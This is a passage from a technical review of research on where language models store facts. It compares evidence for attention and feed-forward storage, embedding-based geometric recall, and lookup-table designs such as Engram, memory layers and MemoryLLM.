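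Venkatesh suspects that Qwen's grouped-query attention causes the bottleneck, because losing one shared set of keys and values disables several heads. Pythia, the comparison model, has no such sharing, but it also differs from Qwen in its training data and tokeniser. Sharing can't by itself explain the pattern that Choe and colleagues found, because their Llama models share keys and values too. Choe and colleagues also compared feed-forward width, number of heads and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently separated the two groups of models.

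### Moving newly learned weights

Fine-tuning offers a more direct test, because researchers can compare a model's weights before and after it learns a fact. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) ran the original model but switched to fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen tokens. Unlike activation patching, which replaces a vector and everything earlier layers put into it, grafting leaves that information in place and changes only how the model processes it.

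They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 10,000 short texts describing 1,000 invented films. A typical test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Using all the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token recovered nearly the full performance of the fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except at those two places gave almost no correct answers. Either place alone was sometimes enough, so the model adds the new fact while processing the name in some cases and retrieves it just before answering in others. The results were similar when the films or actors were real, and when Gemma learned from Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, although either place alone was less effective with the articles.

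The researchers next looked for the components that retrieve the fact at the final token. To get two models that had learned the same task but could recall different facts, they used the tendency of models to learn facts in one direction only. One model was trained only on texts in which, for example, Tom Cruise came before Josh Hartnett. The other was trained on both orders, so only the second model learned to complete a prompt that starts with Hartnett.

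In Gemma and Llama, taking the attention output matrices and feed-forward layers from the second model, and the query, key and value matrices from the first, was almost as effective as taking all the attention and feed-forward weights from the second. Most of the effect came from the second model's weights in the last quarter of the network. Leaving out its attention output matrices lowered accuracy by 29%, so part of what the model had learned about these particular pairs was stored in its attention weights.

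This is the most direct evidence here that attention weights contribute to specific facts in a language model, but it doesn't show that the output matrix contains the co-star's name. Nief and colleagues think the matrix learns to trigger the right retrieval in the feed-forward layers. To do that, it would only need to put information about Hartnett into a form that activates the right neurons there.

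The researchers also did not run this test on facts added at the actor's name, where most evidence for feed-forward storage comes from. Retrieval at the final token, which the test did cover, was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Training with ten passes through repetitive texts may also store facts differently from pretraining, in which a model sees each fact in many contexts over a long period.

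### Heads and feed-forward layers during pretraining

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tracked factual recall during pretraining. They used 40 snapshots and the final version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. For 160 facts, they traced each predicted token back through the network and kept only the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They classified a component as general if it helped predict tokens throughout the sentences. More specialised components helped only with subjects and answers, with the answers for one relation, or with the answer to a single fact.

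| Attention heads | First snapshot | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one relation's answers | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one fact's answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

From one snapshot to the next, fact-specific heads kept their role only 48% of the time and dropped out of the traced routes altogether 29% of the time, while general heads kept their role 95% of the time. All 32 feed-forward layers stayed active throughout, and most of them remained general. Many shifted towards the answers for particular relations at around 150 billion training tokens, when accuracy passed 80%.

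Many of the fact-specific heads probably help carry an answer and can replace one another. If these heads were the main store of those facts, the model would have to keep moving facts between heads without losing them. Some of the turnover may be noise, because a head could qualify by crossing the threshold for just one answer token.

The stability of the feed-forward layers is weak evidence that they are the permanent store. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, which could change roles while the layer as a whole still counted as general. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that they used a much higher threshold for feed-forward layers (0.9) than for heads (0.1).

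### How far to revise the feed-forward account

Attention layers can store facts too, in a head's value and output matrices, and in Gemma and Llama part of what fine-tuning adds is in the attention output matrices. The claim that feed-forward layers do most of the retrieval has held up much better than the claim that only they store facts. Severing them removed at least 70% of the effect in all four models in the table above, including both based on Qwen. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which uses internal signals to make generated text more accurate, also found that removing feed-forward layers affected factual words more distinctly than removing attention layers did. Removing attention layers had a smaller but still notable effect, and removing both kinds of layer did not strengthen the signal.

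Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen models target attention layers more than feed-forward layers, but MEMIT already works well in Qwen2.5-7B by changing only feed-forward weights. This removes much of the practical reason for changing the target, though attention may still store facts. A better test of whether it does would be to teach two copies of a Qwen model different facts about single-token subjects, then exchange only their early attention weights. If the answers changed with those weights, early attention would be doing more than preparing the subject for the feed-forward layers.

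## Can facts be held in embeddings and lookup tables?

A token's embedding enters the residual stream before any layer runs, so a fact about a one-token subject could already be in that token's row of the embedding matrix. In the one-block models of Basareh and colleagues, most of the stored information had to be in the embeddings. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues explain how one embedding could hold several facts and how a model could pick out the right fact.

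### One subject, two relations

The account is geometric because the facts are stored in the arrangement of the embedding vectors. In the associative memories described earlier, the embeddings are random and the weights link them.

The construction gives every possible answer a code made of 1s and −1s. A subject's embedding has one block of entries per relation, containing the code of the subject's answer to that relation, and then a final entry of zero. A relation's embedding is zero except in the final entry, which contains the relation's number.

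Suppose "Eiffel Tower" is a single token, "located in" is relation 1 and "made of" is relation 2. The code for Paris is (1, −1) and the code for iron is (1, 1). Then

Eiffel Tower = (1, −1, 1, 1, 0)

located in = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

The tower's embedding is the sum of (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), for Paris as a location, and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), for iron as a material. Attention adds the embeddings of the subject and the relation, which gives (1, −1, 1, 1, 1).

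The feed-forward layer now has to keep one block and erase the other. If the last entry is j, it gives block number b a penalty p = 2 · |j − b| and replaces each entry x of that block with

ReLU(x − p) − ReLU(−x − p)

When p is 0, this equals x. When p is 2 or more, both terms are zero because x is always between −1 and 1. The layer then adds up the blocks.

| Relation | Location block becomes | Material block becomes | Sum |
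|---|---|---|---|
| located in (1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1), Paris |
| made of (2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1), iron |

The feed-forward weights contain nothing about the Eiffel Tower. They would work equally well for any other subject whose embedding has the same format.

### The storage moves but does not shrink

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that for N subjects and R relations, an embedding width of

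6 · R · log₂ N + 1

is enough. The selecting network's width is also proportional to R · log N, though it has more layers than a standard feed-forward layer. In another version of the proof, R attention heads do the selecting and the model needs no feed-forward layer at all.

The logarithm appears because N codes of length 6 · log₂ N can be chosen so that the dot product of any two different codes is at most three quarters of a code's dot product with itself. The right answer therefore always has the highest score.

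With 4,096 subjects, as many possible answers, and 16 relations, the formula gives a width of 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 to the width. But the embedding matrix needs a row for every subject, so for 4,096 subjects it has about 4.7 million entries. The facts contain at most 4,096 · 16 · 12 ≈ 0.8 million bits, so the construction does not compress them. According to the paper, the total parameter count is similar to that of designs that store the facts in the layers. The advantage is speed, since a model looks up one embedding row per token but multiplies by every weight of a feed-forward layer.

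Questions that chain two relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", can require many more blocks. To answer in one step from x's embedding, the model would need a block for each of the 256 ordered pairs of relations. If it first writes out the wife's name, it can look up her embedding, and 16 blocks are enough again.

### Do trained models find this solution?

The researchers trained one-block transformers on 4,096 subjects with randomly assigned answers. With learned embeddings, a width of 128 was enough to memorise 16 relations perfectly. With embeddings frozen at their random starting values, the model needed a width of 512.

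They then tested whether the trained feed-forward layer had stored particular facts. They drew a new set of random facts, froze everything except the subject embeddings, and calculated new subject embeddings using linear maps that recovered each relation's answer from the old ones. The model reached substantial accuracy on the new facts without retraining, whereas a layer that had memorised the old facts should have performed at chance. When the original training had used frozen random embeddings, the same procedure gave near-chance accuracy.

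The errors made by overly narrow models also fit the account. At a width of 48, the model answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were the same subject's answer to a different relation, as if it had replied "iron" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. In a model with frozen embeddings and 55% accuracy, only 39% of errors were of this kind.

These results make knockouts harder to interpret, because removing the selector would destroy recall of every fact even though its weights store none of the facts.

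### Preliminary evidence from pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained linear probes on five language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. Each probe took the subject's vector and predicted the output-matrix row of the answer's first token. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right token ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on. For facts about people, the average was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network.

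On T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with Wikidata, probes for three of the models ranked the right token first on 53% to 55% of the facts each model knew. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%.

A probe can find information that the model does not use. Some of what a probe finds in the embeddings may also come from the name itself, since a surname often hints at a person's country or language.

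Most names have several tokens, which poses a larger difficulty. If "Eiffel Tower" has no row of its own in the embedding table, early layers have to build the vector that the construction assumes. According to the paper, the structure should emerge in intermediate layers in such cases, much like the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. The geometric account could then explain how a model selects "Paris", but not where the early layers get "Paris" from.

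### Engram: a table of short phrases

One way around this problem is to give short phrases rows of their own. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, did this with Engram, a module developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position in the text, it works as follows:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
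2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. If "Eiffel" and "Tower" are single tokens, the two-token sequence at "Tower" is the whole name.
3. A hash function, which is a fixed arithmetic rule, turns each sequence into a row number. There are far more possible sequences than rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, because two phrases that collide in one table rarely collide in the others.
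4. It fetches the learned rows and joins them into one vector, e.
5. It compares e with the current residual vector h to calculate a gate between 0 and 1.
6. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate and adds it to the residual stream.

The gate is

g = σ(Norm(h) · Norm(W_K · e) / √d)

where W_K is a learned matrix, d is the width of the stream and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The module adds g · W_V · e to the stream, with W_V another learned matrix, plus a small adjustment based on nearby positions. If the number inside σ is 3, the gate is 0.95, and if it is −3, the gate is 0.05. The model can therefore suppress a row that is irrelevant in context or that belongs to a colliding phrase.

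In the published examples, gates open at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but also at the end of "By the way". The table evidently helps with stock phrases as well as facts. Each token has eight gates, and the examples show only those with the clearest patterns.

### A comparison at equal size

Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both have 26.7 billion parameters and use 3.8 billion per token. The Engram version has 55 routed experts per block instead of 72, and it uses the 5.7 billion parameters this frees for lookup tables.

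| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The smallest gains in the results table are on TriviaQA and PopQA, which should have gained the most if the lookup tables were mainly a better store of facts. The researchers' explanation is that the lookup saves early layers the work of piecing together names and phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. In support of this, the vectors after layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those after about layer 12 of the other model. In a smaller model with a single Engram module, the module helped most at layer 2 and less at deeper layers.

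Lookup tables cannot entirely replace experts. In smaller models of fixed size, the loss was lowest when tables held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for a given token.

### Switching the memory off

The researchers also disabled Engram's output in the trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its score on factual tests, with TriviaQA the worst affected, and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

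The two kinds of test give strikingly different results, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The other layers always received Engram's output during training, so switching it off puts the model in a state it wasn't trained to handle, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The result would also be the same if Engram only identified the name and later layers retrieved the fact. The same ambiguity applies to early attention in Qwen models.

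An experiment with image generation shows that this kind of test can mislead. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) measures image quality by FID, a distance from real images for which lower is better. Disabling the module in a trained model raised FID to 115. But a model trained from scratch with a table of fixed random numbers scored 2.53, compared with 2.43 for a learned table. Random rows can't contain knowledge, but they can still act as labels that identify the sequence the network has just read. Language may differ because facts are more arbitrary than image patterns, but a similar control would help distinguish stored facts from labels.

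Rows can hold facts in the stricter sense if someone puts them there. *User as Engram* (2026) describes edits that write facts about individual users into the table. One model recalled every inserted fact when it read the rows at layer 11, but only 25% when it read them at layer 2. Rows read at the later layer could push the answer almost directly into the output. The best layer for inserting a fact was therefore later than the position where Engram helps most in pretraining, which is another case in which editability is a poor guide to how a model normally works.

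The inserted facts were also hard to combine. When a question required two of them in sequence and its last words did not match the phrase that triggers the second, the model answered correctly only 13% of the time, although it recalled the same facts individually 99% of the time.

A model may also learn not to use its table. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two models with hashed phrase tables, and both learned to close the gates. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed its loss by less than 0.001. The attention layers in both models were accidentally trained with the wrong optimiser, so the design may not be the cause.

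### Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

The largest of these tables are in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others. The Engram parameters make up 26% of the total, close to the best share in the earlier experiments. They are split equally between two modules, at layers 1 and 14 (counting from zero).

Each module looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens with eight hash functions per length, which makes 24 tables. A table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers:

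24 · 16 million · 256 ≈ 98 billion parameters per module

For each token, a module reads one row per table, or 6,144 numbers in total. The choice of rows depends only on the text, so the system can fetch them from ordinary computer memory before the layer uses them. In an earlier test by Cheng and colleagues, keeping a 100-billion-parameter table outside the graphics processor slowed generation by less than 3%.

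*NGM* (2026) names Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as another model that, like DeepSeek's, uses tables of hashed phrase embeddings, with gates that depend on context.

### Meta's memory layers

Engram looks up a row by the exact tokens, so it can't match different phrases that have the same meaning. Memory layers search by meaning instead. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced up to three feed-forward layers of a Llama-style model with layers that share one pool of learned keys and values. Each layer compares the residual vector with the keys, selects the best matches, and adds up their values, weighted by a softmax. This design explicitly implements the key-value reading of feed-forward layers, with millions of entries but only a few active at once.

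Comparing every vector with a million keys would be slow, so the layers use a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), which splits each key into two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give 1,024 × 1,024 ≈ 1 million combinations, but the model compares the vector with only 2,048 half-keys.

The table shows results for models built on a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, with Llama 2 7B for comparison.

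| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory layers, 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory layers, 64 million entries | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

Memory layers produce large gains on factual questions, unlike Engram, partly because they were compared with a weaker baseline. Their mixture-of-experts baseline had only four experts per layer and did no better than the ordinary transformer on TriviaQA, whereas Engram's had 72 smaller routed experts and was much stronger than an ordinary transformer. Memory layers also could not replace feed-forward layers entirely. Replacing three worked better than replacing one, but replacing six cancelled the improvement in overall loss.

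### MemoryLLM: feed-forward layers without context

In MemoryLLM, the feed-forward layers themselves become lookup tables. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, changed the block to

h_new = h + Attn(Norm(h)) + FFN(Norm(e))

where e is the current token's embedding. The feed-forward layer no longer reads the residual stream, so its output depends only on which token is at that position. After training, one can calculate the output for every token in the vocabulary and store the results. For the version with about a billion parameters, this takes 24 layers · 128,256 tokens · 2,048 numbers ≈ 6.3 billion numbers, nearly eight times as many as the feed-forward weights that produce them.

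The feed-forward layers of such a model receive the same input at "Tower" whether the phrase is "Eiffel Tower" or "Blackpool Tower". They can supply general associations with towers, but attention is needed to identify which tower the text is about.

The researchers tested what the tables contribute by halving the feed-forward outputs. Scores fell by 70% on LAMBADA, 39% on ARC-Easy and 31% on SIQA, which they class as recall tasks, and by 11% or less on four tasks they class as reasoning. This grouping is questionable. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which usually depends on the passage itself and not on stored facts. On Winogrande, one of the reasoning tasks, the intact model scored only 52% where guessing gives 50%, so its score had little room to fall.

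### What designed memories reveal about ordinary models

The model improved when Engram replaced almost a quarter of the routed experts. Some of the experts' work in an ordinary model is therefore probably simple enough for a table of two- and three-token phrases to do. The pattern of gains suggests that much of this work may be recognising names and stock phrases, and less of it retrieving facts about them.

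Where a model with lookup tables stores a fact doesn't reliably show where the model would store it without them. The version without Engram scored almost as well on TriviaQA, so it must have stored most of the same answers in its other weights. Training uses whatever storage the model's design makes convenient, and the tables in *Think Twice* were available but went unused.

MemoryLLM removes the feed-forward layers' access to context. With 737 million parameters, its perplexity was 12% higher than that of an ordinary transformer of the same size, so ordinary feed-forward layers must do more than look up single tokens. But Jaiswal and colleagues closed most of the gap in a billion-parameter model by letting three eighths of the feed-forward parameters read the residual stream again, while the other five eighths still worked from the token alone. This result concerns overall prediction in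 small models, and recall of facts about multi-token names may depend more on the parameters that read the stream.
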